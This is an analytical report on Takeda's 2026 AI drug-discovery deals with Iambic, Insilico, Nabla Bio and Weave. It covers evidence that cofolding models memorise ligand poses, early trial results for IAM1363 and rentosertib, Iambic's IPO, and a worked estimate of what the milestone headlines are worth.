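A high score on PoseBusters may be weak evidence of how well a model handles new drugs, because most of the benchmark's complexes resemble ones in the models' training data. The best evidence comes from *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), by Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues at the University of Basel. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has been available since 2025 and contains 2,600 complexes that became public after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they tested: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and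 Boltz-1.

For each complex, the team looked for the most similar one in the training data. It measured similarity by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes had in common by a score for how well their small molecules overlapped in shape and chemical features. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. The researchers conclude that the models "largely memorize" the positions of small molecules from their training data.

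They tested this explanation in several ways. In one test, they took the small molecule's position from the most similar training complex and fitted the new molecule to it. This copying did almost as well as AlphaFold 3 on the familiar complexes. In another, they gave a conventional docking program the true shape of the protein and its pocket. The program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones are not harder for physical reasons.

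Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more public database entries than Boltz-1, so more of the test complexes resembled its training data. But it did no better than Boltz-1 on complexes that had the same low similarity to each model's training data.

The models usually found the right pocket but put the molecule in it the wrong way. This is a particular problem during a design-make-test-analyze cycle, in which chemists make a series of small changes to one compound. Škrinjar and colleagues warn that a small change can alter how a molecule binds, but a model may still predict with high confidence the position it learned from a similar compound.

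Researchers found that 87% of the PoseBusters complexes scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data. NeuralPLexer3's 80% success rate on PoseBusters therefore probably overstates how well it would perform on new compounds.

#### How far this applies to NeuralPLexer

Škrinjar and colleagues did not test NeuralPLexer3, which is designed differently from the four models they tested. The closest evidence is a test in Iambic's own paper, where NeuralPLexer3 correctly placed 60.7% of 572 small molecules from newer structures. These were chosen because the molecule or the pocket differed greatly from the training data. The result is almost 20 percentage points below the model's PoseBusters score.

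Qiao and colleagues read this as a sign that the model performs well on new targets and molecules. It does show that NeuralPLexer3 can do more than copy its training data, but the figure could still be too high. Škrinjar's team found that common filters for removing familiar complexes miss many of them, for example when two proteins have quite different sequences but nearly the same pocket.

The five companies' test of their shared OpenFold3 model supports the same conclusion, since Boltz-2 did less than half as well on their private structures as on a public benchmark. Takeda has not published a test of NeuralPLexer on its own structures or said whether NeuralPLexer or the shared model works better for its projects. If the shared model is more accurate on Takeda's compounds, NeuralPLexer may be most useful where speed matters or to check the shared model's predictions.

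Independent tests also suggest which tasks suit these models. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) concludes that co-folding models generally beat docking but have trouble with new binding positions. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compared AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 with the docking program DOCK3.7 across a range of targets. According to the journal's reviewers, the co-folding models were better at predicting how known compounds bind, while docking was better at picking out promising compounds from a large collection. The models also missed rare changes in the protein's shape. If NeuralPLexer behaves similarly, it should help Takeda more with improving a compound than with finding the first hit.

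#### Newer models

Newer models score higher overall. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its model produced accurate and physically possible structures for 85.2% of Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. These results count a success if any of five predictions is correct, but a chemist with five different predictions would not know which to trust. Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, points out that Pearl and OpenFold3 also do worse on complexes that differ from their training data. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs said its IsoDDE model can handle large changes in protein shape. BioAtlas' *Induced-fit co-folding beyond familiar targets* (2026) notes that the developer reported these results itself and cautions that such claims depend heavily on how the developer builds the test.

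A less accurate model can still be useful if chemists can tell when it is wrong. NeuralPLexer3's confidence scores seem to help. In the more confident half of its PoseBusters predictions, 96.7% were correct, which implies about 64% for the other half. A chemist could use the confident predictions and test the rest experimentally. But most PoseBusters structures resemble ones in the model's training data, and the scores may be less reliable for unfamiliar structures.

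Confidence scores are much worse at choosing between several predictions for the same complex. Škrinjar and colleagues generated 25 structures for each complex and found that the one a model ranked first was usually little better than one picked at random. *Pyrite* (2026) reports the same weakness in three newer models, Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2, whose confidence scores barely beat chance. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) instead proposes checking whether the 25 predictions agree with one another. NeuralPLexer3 is fast enough to make this practical, since 25 predictions would take less than 13 minutes even at 30 seconds each.

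### Enchant and the weekly cycle

A compound that fits its target can still fail because it is toxic or the body breaks it down too quickly. Iambic uses a second model, Enchant, to predict these problems. Enchant is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and it is multimodal, meaning it can take in several kinds of data.

Enchant's inputs include molecular structures, protein sequences, tables of laboratory results, physics data, biomedical text and images, according to a September 2026 description that IntuitionLabs cites. It predicts preclinical and clinical endpoints, which are measurements, such as how long a drug stays in the blood, that researchers make in the laboratory, in animals and in patients.

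Results from people are scarce because companies test far more compounds in cells and animals than in patients. A model that learns from both kinds of data may find patterns in the cell and animal results that improve its predictions about people. This approach is reasonable for properties such as absorption, which depend largely on the molecule. It is less likely to work for predicting whether patients will get better, which also depends on choosing the right target. Iambic's announcement of the Takeda agreement gives no accuracy figures for Enchant.

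In the announcement, NeuralPLexer is the only model named for Takeda's own use. Iambic can apply Enchant in the joint programmes, but it is unclear whether Takeda's scientists can run it themselves.

In the joint programmes, Iambic combines its models with automated chemistry. AI generates molecular designs, machines help make and test them, and the results guide the next round. Iambic has described the AI that generates the designs in less detail than NeuralPLexer. The company says it completes a design-make-test cycle every week. At that pace, 20 rounds would take under five months, compared with more than two years at six weeks per round. Real programmes are unlikely to save that much time, because making some compounds and running animal studies take longer than a week.

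### IAM1363, Iambic's own cancer drug

IAM1363, a cancer pill that Iambic designed for its own pipeline, is the best evidence for the company's whole approach, rather than for NeuralPLexer alone. Takeda has no disclosed rights to the drug, since its licence covers compounds from the joint research.

IAM1363 blocks HER2, a cell-surface receptor with a kinase on its inner end. Some breast cancers and other tumours have too much HER2 or a mutated form, which makes them grow. Several approved drugs already act on HER2. As with zasocitinib, the target was well established, so the drug tests Iambic's ability to design a molecule more than its ability to choose a target.

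Iambic wanted IAM1363 to block both normal and mutated HER2, leave other kinases alone and reach tumours in the brain. BioWorld reported in March 2026 that it is the first known "type II" HER2 inhibitor, meaning that it binds the kinase in an inactive shape. Inactive shapes often differ more between kinases than active ones do, which can make a drug more selective. Co-folding models are known to have difficulty with inactive shapes. Škrinjar and colleagues describe a kinase that was in this inactive shape in the experiment, but that AlphaFold 3 predicted in the active shape.

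Iambic took IAM1363 from discovery to the first patient in less than two years, according to IntuitionLabs. The work before human trials usually takes four to six years in the industry, but that includes finding and confirming a target, which Iambic could largely skip. Iambic's pace was still fast, and it is the strongest support for Takeda's hope of reaching an IND sooner, though IAM1363 is Iambic's lead programme and may not be typical.

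The result does not test NeuralPLexer3, because Iambic was already reporting the drug's rapid progress in late 2023, about a year before it described that version of the model. NeuralPLexer2 finished training only in October 2023, so the drug's design relied on earlier tools and on the company's chemists and laboratory.

#### Results in patients

The first trial is a Phase 1/1b study in people with advanced cancers that have HER2 alterations (Iambic, *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363*, 2025). It is open-label, so patients and doctors know what the patients are taking. Iambic presented early results at the European Society for Medical Oncology congress in October 2025.

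Many of the patients had already received several other treatments, including drugs against HER2. IntuitionLabs reports partial responses in a group of 18 patients with measurable tumours in the body and three with measurable tumours in the brain, but gives no response rate. A partial response usually means the tumours have shrunk by at least 30%. Advanced tumours rarely shrink that much without treatment, so the responses are good evidence that the drug works against some cancers, even without a comparison group.

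These results are weak evidence of how well IAM1363 works. If 6 of the 18 patients had responded, for example, the true response rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 59%. The results for the brain tumour group are even more uncertain because it had only three patients. Tumour shrinkage also does not show that patients live longer, and without a direct comparison nobody can tell whether IAM1363 is better than existing HER2 drugs.

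As of October 2026, IAM1363 was still in Phase 1, and Iambic was preparing for mid-stage trials. Iambic has also agreed with Jazz Pharmaceuticals to test the drug in breast cancer with zanidatamab, Jazz's HER2 antibody. If the combination works, it will be harder to tell how much IAM1363 contributed.

Iambic's other drugs are at earlier stages. On 5 October 2026 it announced that it had submitted an IND for IAM217, which blocks KIF18A, a protein that some cancer cells need in order to divide. IAM217 will be a useful second case for judging Iambic's speed, because one fast programme could be an exception. A third drug, IAM-C1, acts on two kinases involved in cell division and has not reached human trials.

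### The October 2026 share sale

Iambic raised $150 million on 14 October 2026 by selling about 9.4 million shares to the public at $16 each, according to Wu (2026), in *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO*. It had previously raised $462 million from private investors. The sale valued the company at about $758 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Iambic's $150M IPO Tests the Promise of AI-Designed Cancer Drugs* (2026).

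That valuation is less than half of the $1.7 billion in possible payments from Takeda, even though it also covers IAM1363, Iambic's other drugs and its technology. Investors evidently expected Iambic to receive only a small part of the money, or to wait many years for it.

Iambic plans to spend about $75 million of the proceeds on IAM1363, $30 million on its two earlier-stage drugs and $20 million on its AI platform. Takeda's upfront payment of $27 million is more than the platform's share, so the agreement is a significant source of money for Iambic even if Takeda never owes a milestone payment. Most of the new money is planned for Iambic's own drugs, and Takeda's programmes may have to compete with them for the same scientists' time.

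Bell (2026), in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*, reported that Iambic's shares rose to about $24.50 within two days, more than 50% above the offer price. Earlier AI drug companies have done badly on the stock market. Exscientia's shares had lost about 80% of their initial value when Recursion agreed to buy it in 2024. Recursion's own shares have fallen from $18 to just under $4. A similar fall would make it harder for Iambic to raise money for new versions of NeuralPLexer, and Takeda's access to the model is worth most if Iambic keeps improving it.

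## July to December 2026: the Insilico and Weave agreements and new leadership

Takeda added Insilico Medicine as its third design partner in July 2026, five months after signing with Iambic. Insilico, a biotechnology company that went public in Hong Kong in December 2025, will use its Pharma.AI platform to find drug candidates across Takeda's therapeutic areas. Insilico has taken one of its own AI-designed drugs into Phase III, a later stage than Nabla Bio or Iambic has reached.

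### The Insilico agreement

Takeda and Insilico announced their agreement on 2 July. Insilico will receive about $60 million in project initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones, according to Insilico Medicine's *Partnership to leverage Pharma.AI platform for novel drug candidates* (2026). Later milestones could bring the total to about $600 million, and Insilico would also earn royalties on sales.

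The $60 million in near-term money is 10% of the Insilico agreement's total. Iambic's upfront payment was 1.6% of its total, but the two figures are not quite comparable because Insilico must reach milestones to earn part of the $60 million. Neither Insilico nor Takeda has disclosed how much is due on signing. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico keeps partnership sprint apace in $600M biobucks collab with Takeda* (2026) describes the whole $60 million as upfront, but the wording of Insilico Medicine's stock exchange filing does not support that.

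Insilico leads the discovery work and must find molecules that meet predefined scientific and early development criteria. Takeda then takes the selected candidates through human trials and has exclusive worldwide rights to develop, make and sell them. Takeda seems to be buying molecules from Insilico rather than tools, since the announcement contains no mention of access to Pharma.AI for Takeda's own scientists. Under the February agreement with Iambic, they can use NeuralPLexer.

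Neither company has said who chooses the targets. The Chinese version of the announcement, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能与武田制药达成超6亿美元战略合作，以生成式AI赋能多领域药物发现* (2026), says that Takeda selected the therapeutic areas, and Takeda is contributing its knowledge of disease biology, so Takeda probably has a large say in the choice. Insilico's most ambitious claim is that AI can find both a good target and a good molecule. If Takeda supplies the targets, the agreement will not test whether AI can find them.

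Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder and chief executive, told Fierce Biotech that he ranks Takeda, Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly as the three drug companies most capable in AI, and that Takeda probably underrates itself. His opinion is not independent, because Takeda is a new Insilico customer and Lilly is also a customer. Insilico's 2026 agreements with Lilly, SK Biopharm and Servier are worth up to $2.75 billion, $2.5 billion and $888 million respectively, all more than Takeda's. Zhavoronkov does not plan to expand the workforce much and expects automation to fill the gaps, so Takeda's projects will have to share Insilico's scientists with projects from several larger agreements.

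### How Pharma.AI gets from a target to a compound

Pharma.AI is a group of programs for different stages of drug research. Insilico has published the most detail about using them to find rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). In IPF, scar tissue builds up in the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the disease but do not reverse it.

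The work went roughly as follows, according to Insilico Medicine (2026) and, for the design requirements, *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*:

1. PandaOmics, the target-finding program, ranked possible targets for IPF. It combined molecular data from scarred tissue with maps of biological networks, published papers and patents, and it also scored each target for links to ageing. TNIK, a kinase involved in scarring and inflammation, came top in the search among kinases and receptors.
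2. Chemistry42, a generative program, proposed small molecules to block TNIK. They had to form a hydrogen bond with one particular amino acid in the kinase's hinge, the strip that connects its two halves. They also needed a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket.
3. Chemists made and tested compounds and improved them, with help from a crystal structure of the part of TNIK that the drug binds. Insilico says it makes only 60 to 200 molecules in a typical programme.
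4. The team chose a candidate and tested it in animals and then in people. Insilico uses another program, inClinico, to predict how trials will turn out.

The first step distinguishes rentosertib from zasocitinib and Iambic's IAM1363, which both act on targets that were already supported by strong evidence. But PandaOmics draws on papers and patents as well as raw biological data, so its ranking depends partly on what other scientists have already noticed.

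*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the project took about 18 months from target discovery to candidate selection. Insilico now gives an average of 12 to 18 months for its programmes, compared with two and a half to four years for conventional methods, a saving of one to three years per programme. Both figures are the company's own, but it has a longer record than most competitors, with 31 candidates, 13 of which have received IND clearance.

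Zhavoronkov does not claim that the speed carries over into trials. He told reporters in July that after the candidate stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

### Rentosertib in patients

Insilico first tested rentosertib for safety in 78 healthy people, and a separate Phase I trial in China gave similar results. The Phase IIa trial followed at 22 sites in China. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) published its results in *Nature Medicine* as *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Several of them, including Zhavoronkov, work for Insilico.

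The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of about 18. One group took a placebo, and the others took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. Patients could stay on their usual IPF drugs.

The main aim was to check safety, and Insilico Medicine reports similar rates of adverse events in all four groups. These events included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium, though they were rare.

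The trial attracted attention for a secondary result, the change in forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day, a striking result in a disease that normally gets worse. It fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on placebo, a difference of about 119 mL. Insilico also saw a trend towards better results at higher doses.

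The result is also fragile. In a group of 18, a 500 mL change in a single patient moves the average by 28 mL. With groups this small, chance could also have left one group with milder disease or better background treatment. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The trial is a good reason to run a larger one but does not establish that rentosertib works.

Insilico decided to skip a Phase IIb trial in China and go straight to Phase III, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Companies often run a Phase IIb trial first to confirm the effect and settle the dose. Skipping it saves time, but much of the risk usually resolved in Phase II remains in Phase III.

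Insilico launched the Phase III trial on 7 July 2026. The randomised, double-blind trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital leads it. Proffitt reports that Insilico expects to need about 50 sites. The table shows the company's timetable and the drug's history.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico identifies TNIK as a target | End of 2019 |
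| Insilico chooses the candidate | About 18 months later |
| *Nature Medicine* publishes the Phase IIa results | 2025 |
| Insilico launches Phase III | July 2026 |
| Last patient joins the trial | November 2028 (planned) |
| First Phase III results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Application for approval | March 2030 (planned) |
| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) |

If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years from target to approval, about three years less than the industry average of 14. The design work took only 18 months of those 11 years. Evidence from outside China will have to come from other trials. Insilico has planned a 60-patient Phase IIa trial in the United States, and Citeline also mentions a US Phase IIb/III study.

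Takeda has no disclosed rights to rentosertib. Success in Phase III would be the best evidence yet that an AI system can pick a new target that matters in patients, but it would be only one case, based on the software Insilico had in 2019. Failure would be hard to interpret, because a well-designed molecule can still fail if the target is wrong. The first results are three years away, and Takeda will have to judge Insilico's molecules by its own laboratory tests long before then.

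### Weave and the paperwork of drug development

Weave Bio (2026), a San Francisco software company, announced on 2 September 2026 that Takeda would use its AI platform in 14 active drug programmes to help write documents for regulators. The company did not name the programmes or disclose financial terms in the announcement.

Takeda and Weave had already worked together for at least a year, starting with the investigational new drug application (IND). Like other regulatory filings, the IND follows a standard format with numbered modules. Module 4 contains the full reports of laboratory and animal studies, and Module 2 contains written summaries. Weave's software reads the reports and drafts the summaries. Each sentence and table in the draft links to the paragraph it came from so that a reviewer can check it, according to HLTH's *Weave Bio and Takeda Expand AI Regulatory Automation* (2026).

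The collaboration later expanded to cover the questions that regulators send while they review a filing. Companies often have to answer these quickly and may have to search thousands of pages to do so. In November 2025 Weave introduced a tool, developed with Takeda, that extracts the questions, tracks them and drafts replies from source documents and earlier submissions, HLTH (2025) reported.

Scientists from both companies measured the effect on IND summaries in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025). Weave and HLTH give these results from the study and from later use:

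| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to a first draft of the IND summaries | About 3 hours, down from about 100 |
| Overall preparation time | 60% shorter |
| Faithfulness of drafts to the source reports | About 95% |
| Errors in extracting more than 100 regulators' questions | None found |
| Average quality score for drafted answers | 68%, against a goal of 50% to 70% |

Weave promotes the 97% cut in drafting time, but the 60% cut in preparation time is a more useful figure because people still have to check and correct a draft. If a faithfulness score of 95% means that one statement in 20 does not match its source, a reviewer would have to find about 20 mistakes in a summary with 400 statements. The quality score for answers is even lower, and Weave's own goal suggests that it intends the drafts as starting points.

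Nahid Latif, Takeda's chief regulatory officer, said that regulatory staff remain responsible for the content, for verifying it and for the final decisions. This is consistent with the principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published in January 2026, which call for human oversight of AI in drug development.

The 97 hours saved on drafting equal about two and a half weeks of one person's time, a tiny part of a 14-year process. But this saving is far more certain than any benefit from the discovery agreements, because Takeda can measure it on every filing and it does not depend on whether the drug works. Faster answers to regulators could also shorten the wait for an approval, but neither company has reported this happening.

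### Kim takes over and Plump prepares to leave

Julie Kim became Takeda's chief executive on 24 June 2026, a week before the Insilico announcement. She succeeded Christophe Weber, who had led the company for 12 years, and is the first woman to run it. Takeda had named her as his successor in January 2025 (The Japan Times, 2025). Kim joined in 2019, when Takeda bought the drugmaker Shire, and ran Takeda's US business from 2022.

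Kim took over a company that is trying to cut costs. According to Van Arnum (2026), in *New CEO Takes the Helm of Takeda*, the company made a net loss of ¥152.4 billion in the year to March 2026, mainly because it set aside money for a lawsuit, and a restructuring is meant to save ¥200 billion a year by fiscal 2028. Takeda also expects to lose exclusivity on Entyvio, its top-selling drug. Kim set out her priorities the day after her appointment. Horiguchi (2026), in *Takeda Turns the Page to Kim’s “10-Year” Era*, calls them a bet on new drugs and AI.

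Kim has talked about AI mostly as a way to make the whole company faster and leaner. Morning Sun's *Takeda's First Female CEO Puts AI at the Heart* reports that she plans to rely on it to run a leaner business. In an October 2025 conversation with Goldman Sachs, she discussed how AI and data from everyday medical care could speed up drug development and patients' access to drugs. In January, Andy Plump argued for using AI to find molecules that Takeda could not find otherwise. These aims are compatible but could compete for money. Software like Weave's can save staff time within months, while a discovery agreement may take more than a decade to produce a drug.

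The company's structure also reflects the broader view of AI. A new Transformation Office, which Takeda (2026) announced in January, has coordinated change across the company, including AI projects, since April 2026. Its head is Lauren Duprey, previously the chief human resources officer. Her appointment suggests Takeda expects much of the difficulty to be in how people work, which fits Chris Arendt's account of uneven enthusiasm among staff.

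Plump's departure is the bigger change for research. Takeda (2026) announced on 10 September that he would retire in June 2027, after about 12 years at the company. In *Takeda’s long-term R&D head announces exit after major pipeline reorganization*, Masson (2026) reports that a spokesperson called it a personal decision. Plump will lead research and development until Takeda names a successor, and then help with the handover. As of early December 2026, Takeda has not named a successor.

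Arendt provides some continuity, having spoken for Takeda as chief scientific officer when it announced the Nabla Bio, Iambic and Insilico agreements. Arendt described the Insilico deal as part of a move to an "AI-native discovery model". But Plump's successor will help decide which programmes continue, and therefore which milestone payments Takeda makes.

The Weave agreement appears to be Takeda's most recent AI agreement. Apart from the redesigned antibody that Plump described in January, neither Takeda nor its partners have publicly reported a specific molecule from the Nabla Bio or Iambic work. The Insilico projects have barely begun.

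## How the agreements divide protein and small-molecule design

Takeda has hired Nabla Bio to design protein drugs and Iambic to design small molecules. Insilico's agreement covers "novel therapeutics" without naming a type. They are probably small molecules, since Insilico's record is in small-molecule drugs such as rentosertib.

The table compares the terms that Nabla Bio (2025), Iambic and Insilico Medicine announced. The amount of Iambic's upfront payment and the terms of Takeda's licence come from IntuitionLabs, which took them from Iambic's prospectus.

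| | Nabla Bio | Iambic | Insilico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of drug | Protein drugs, including multispecifics | Small molecules | Undisclosed, probably small molecules |
| Research areas | Across Takeda's therapeutic areas | At first, oncology and gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease | Across Takeda's therapeutic areas |
| Breadth | Early-stage programmes generally, number undisclosed | A "select set" of priority programmes, number undisclosed | Undisclosed |
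| Who designs | Nabla, with Takeda's share undisclosed | Iambic and Takeda jointly | Insilico leads |
| Who makes and tests the designs | Nabla's laboratory, with Takeda's share undisclosed | Iambic's automated laboratory, with Takeda's share undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Tools for Takeda's own use | None announced | NeuralPLexer | None announced |
| Takeda's rights | Undisclosed | Licence to qualifying compounds from the joint research | Exclusive worldwide rights to selected drugs |
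| Near-term payments | $10–99 million, including research costs | $27 million upfront, plus research costs and an access fee of undisclosed size | About $60 million, including some milestones |
| Success-based payments | May exceed $1 billion | Could exceed $1.7 billion | Could bring the total to about $600 million |
| Royalties | None announced | Yes, rate undisclosed | Yes, rates undisclosed |

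The three headline figures total about $3.3 billion. The near-term payments total between $97 million and $186 million, excluding Iambic's research costs and access fee. Even the higher figure is about 4% of Takeda's annual research and development spending, and the payments will probably be spread over several years.

### Why proteins and small molecules need different design models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which cells build from 20 standard kinds. A model designs a protein by choosing an amino acid for each position. If an antibody's six binding loops have 60 positions in total, there are 20^60, or about 10^78, possible sequences. That is far more than the 10^20 to 10^24 small drug-like molecules that chemists could in theory make. But all the sequences use the same 20 building blocks, and a laboratory can try to produce any sequence by putting its gene into cells.

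Small molecules have no standard set of building blocks and no fixed order, so a design model has to specify the atoms, the bonds between them and the molecule's handedness. Many structures that obey the rules of chemistry are very hard to make, and each new one may need its own series of reactions. A model that ignores synthesis can therefore produce excellent designs that chemists can't make and test.

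Protein and small-molecule models also differ in their training data. Protein models can learn from billions of natural sequences, preserved by evolution because the proteins fold and work. Small-molecule models rely more on measurements of compounds that chemists chose to make, often for a few popular targets. The public structure archive also has far fewer examples of drugs bound to their targets than of proteins alone or with other proteins.

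Protein designs are also easier to test in large numbers than small molecules. Nabla can measure 10,000 to 100,000 designs in one round, while Insilico makes 60 to 200 compounds in a typical programme. In a yeast screen, each cell displays one protein design and carries the gene for it. Scientists can mix the cells, pick out those that bind the target and read their genes to identify the designs. Most small molecules carry no such label. Chemists can attach DNA tags to them, but this limits the reactions they can use, and they have to remake any hits without the tags.

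A small-molecule company therefore has to learn more from each measurement. Iambic builds physical principles into its models partly so that they need less data.

Small molecules and protein drugs that bind well can still fail, usually for different reasons. The body may absorb a small molecule poorly or break it down within hours, while a protein drug is more likely to clump, unfold or provoke an immune reaction. Data on which antibodies clump therefore do little to help a model predict how quickly the liver will break down a small molecule.

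Iambic built Enchant to predict such problems in small molecules. Its third version has 41 billion parameters and was trained on more than 6,000 molecular properties, according to pharmaphorum's *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner* (2026). Nabla would need different measurements to build an equivalent for antibodies.

### Models that handle both

A single model can already predict structures for both types of drug. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and NeuralPLexer3 can each predict how a protein binds a small molecule or another protein, and Isomorphic Labs has tested IsoDDE on both small molecules and antibodies. The OpenFold3 model that Takeda owns with four other companies improved at both kinds of prediction after training on the companies' private structures. However, these models predict the structure of a molecule that a scientist or another model has already proposed.

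Models that propose new molecules are mostly still specialised. BoltzGen, an open model from 2025, can design binders for many kinds of target, including small molecules, but the binders are always proteins or peptides. UniMoMo, an academic model from the same year, comes closer to covering both proteins and small molecules. It builds small molecules, peptides and antibodies from blocks that are either amino acids or small chemical fragments. Training on all three types improved its results in computer benchmarks, but these are much weaker evidence than laboratory tests.

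A company can also offer both types of design through separate programs, as Insilico does in Pharma.AI with Generative Biologics for protein drugs and Chemistry42 for small molecules. A general-purpose AI model may be able to handle both by running a protein-design tool for one project and a chemistry tool for the next. Anthropic's Claude models have already designed proteins that bind their targets.

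These developments weaken the case for paying for two structure predictors more than the case for having two design partners. Nabla's laboratory is set up to produce and test proteins, and Iambic's to synthesise small molecules, so Takeda would still need both kinds of laboratory even if one model could do all the design work. The case for a single partner would be much stronger if one company showed good laboratory results for both types of drug.

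### One receptor, a pill and an antibody

Both proteins and small molecules can reach some targets, such as HER2, the receptor that Iambic's cancer pill IAM1363 blocks. HER2 crosses the cell membrane, with one end outside the cell and a kinase inside. The antibodies trastuzumab and zanidatamab bind the outer end, while IAM1363 enters the cell and binds the kinase.

The antibodies have two main advantages. The outer end of HER2 differs enough from those of related receptors for an antibody to easily bind to HER2 and not to them. The kinases are more alike, and many HER2 pills also block a related receptor, EGFR, which can make them more toxic. pharmaphorum reports that IAM1363 has very little tendency to interact with EGFR. An antibody can also mark a cancer cell for the immune system to destroy, or carry a toxic drug into the cell, while a pill like IAM1363 only blocks the receptor's signal.

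The pill's clearest advantage is in the brain, where some HER2-positive cancers spread. The walls of the brain's blood vessels keep most antibodies out, but some small molecules can get through. A pill may also work better against mutations that keep the kinase active whatever happens to the part of the receptor outside the cell. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'IAM-1363'* lists a September 2025 report that IAM1363 outperformed standard drugs in laboratory models of HER2-positive lung cancer, though such models often fail to predict results in patients.

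Small molecules and proteins can also be used together. Iambic (2025) plans to test IAM1363, a pill, in combination with the antibody zanidatamab. The pill would block the receptor from inside the cell, while the antibody would act on it from outside.

#### How a company chooses

The target often settles the choice, because antibodies rarely reach targets inside cells and small molecules generally need a pocket.

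When either a protein or a small molecule could work, the choice depends more on what the drug has to do and which drugs it will compete with. A drug for brain tumours has to reach the brain, and one meant to kill cells may need the immune system's help. Much of zasocitinib's appeal in psoriasis is that patients can take a pill instead of injecting an IL-23 antibody.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, as passed, also gave companies a financial reason to prefer a protein drug over a small molecule when the two were otherwise close. It allowed negotiated Medicare prices to take effect about nine years after approval for small molecules and about 13 years for biologics.

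Takeda has to choose between a protein and a small molecule itself. Nabla has a financial interest in recommending a protein and Iambic in recommending a small molecule, and neither agreement includes a published process for comparing the two. For an important target, Takeda could try both for a few months, since both partners work in short cycles. Even if Takeda eventually chose a small molecule, it could use an early antibody to test in animals whether blocking the target helps.

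### An on-call service and a list of programmes

Nabla works on Takeda's most pressing early-stage problems, while Iambic works on selected priority programmes. Iambic has not announced the targets or how many there are, although IntuitionLabs refers to "2–3 announced targets".

The difference makes technical sense. Nabla can deliver a batch of antibody designs within weeks, so Takeda can bring it in when a project runs into trouble, as it did with the antibody that clumped. A small-molecule programme usually needs many rounds of chemistry, and Iambic has to stay with each one for months or years, so it can take on only a limited number at a time.

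Iambic's technology could end up in more of Takeda's projects than Nabla's, even though the Nabla agreement sounds broader. Takeda's chemists can use NeuralPLexer on programmes outside the selected set. Takeda has no announced access to JAM, so it apparently has to go through Nabla for each protein design.

Nabla's results will also be harder for outsiders to judge. If the agreement covered a fixed list of programmes, Takeda could report how many produced a candidate and how long each took. With an on-call service, there is no obvious total to compare successes against, and Takeda can choose which successes to talk about.

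### Whether Insilico duplicates Iambic

If Insilico is designing small molecules, its work overlaps with Iambic's. Both companies combine generative design with laboratory testing, and both promise to reach a candidate faster than usual. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told Fierce Biotech that the company consistently takes nine to 18 months to find a candidate for targets of moderate to high novelty.

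The Insilico agreement does fill some gaps. It covers all of Takeda's therapeutic areas, including neuroscience, which is not on Iambic's initial list. Because Insilico leads the discovery work, Takeda's own chemists may do less work than in the joint programmes with Iambic. Insilico has more experience with new targets, such as the one rentosertib acts on, but that will matter less if Takeda mostly assigns it well-established ones.

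Having two suppliers also gives Takeda more capacity. Iambic's other partners include Lundbeck, Revolution Medicines, Jazz and Bayer, and it added AbbVie in 2026. AbbVie's agreement covers immunology, neuroscience and oncology, which overlap with Takeda's interests, so the two companies could compete for the same Iambic chemists. In February, pharmaphorum's *Takeda signs $1.7bn AI alliance with Iambic* described Takeda's agreement as probably Iambic's largest. AbbVie has not disclosed what it is paying, so Takeda may no longer be Iambic's biggest customer.

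Insilico therefore seems to be mainly a second supplier of small molecules, covering a wider range of diseases and taking more responsibility for the work. The overlap would be useful if Takeda compared the two companies on similar targets, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

### What a $1.7 billion headline is worth

As an invented example, suppose a $1.7 billion agreement covers four programmes. Each triggers payments of $15 million when its drug enters its first human trial, $160 million on approval and $250 million when it reaches its sales targets. Takeda and Iambic have not published their actual payment schedule.

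Assume that all four drugs enter trials and that every approved drug reaches its sales targets, both of which are generous assumptions. At Chancellor's industry average, 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase I win approval. The expected payment is then:

4 × [$15 million + 0.067 × ($160 million + $250 million)] ≈ $170 million

That average is 10% of the headline figure, but Takeda would be unlikely to pay a total close to the average. The table shows the possible totals if each drug's success is independent of the others.

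| Drugs approved | Chance | Total success-based payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | $60 million |
| One | 22% | $470 million |
| Two | 2% | $880 million |
| Three or four | 0.1% | $1.29–1.7 billion |

In about three cases out of four, Takeda would pay only for the four trial entries. The chance that it would pay the full $1.7 billion is about one in 50,000.

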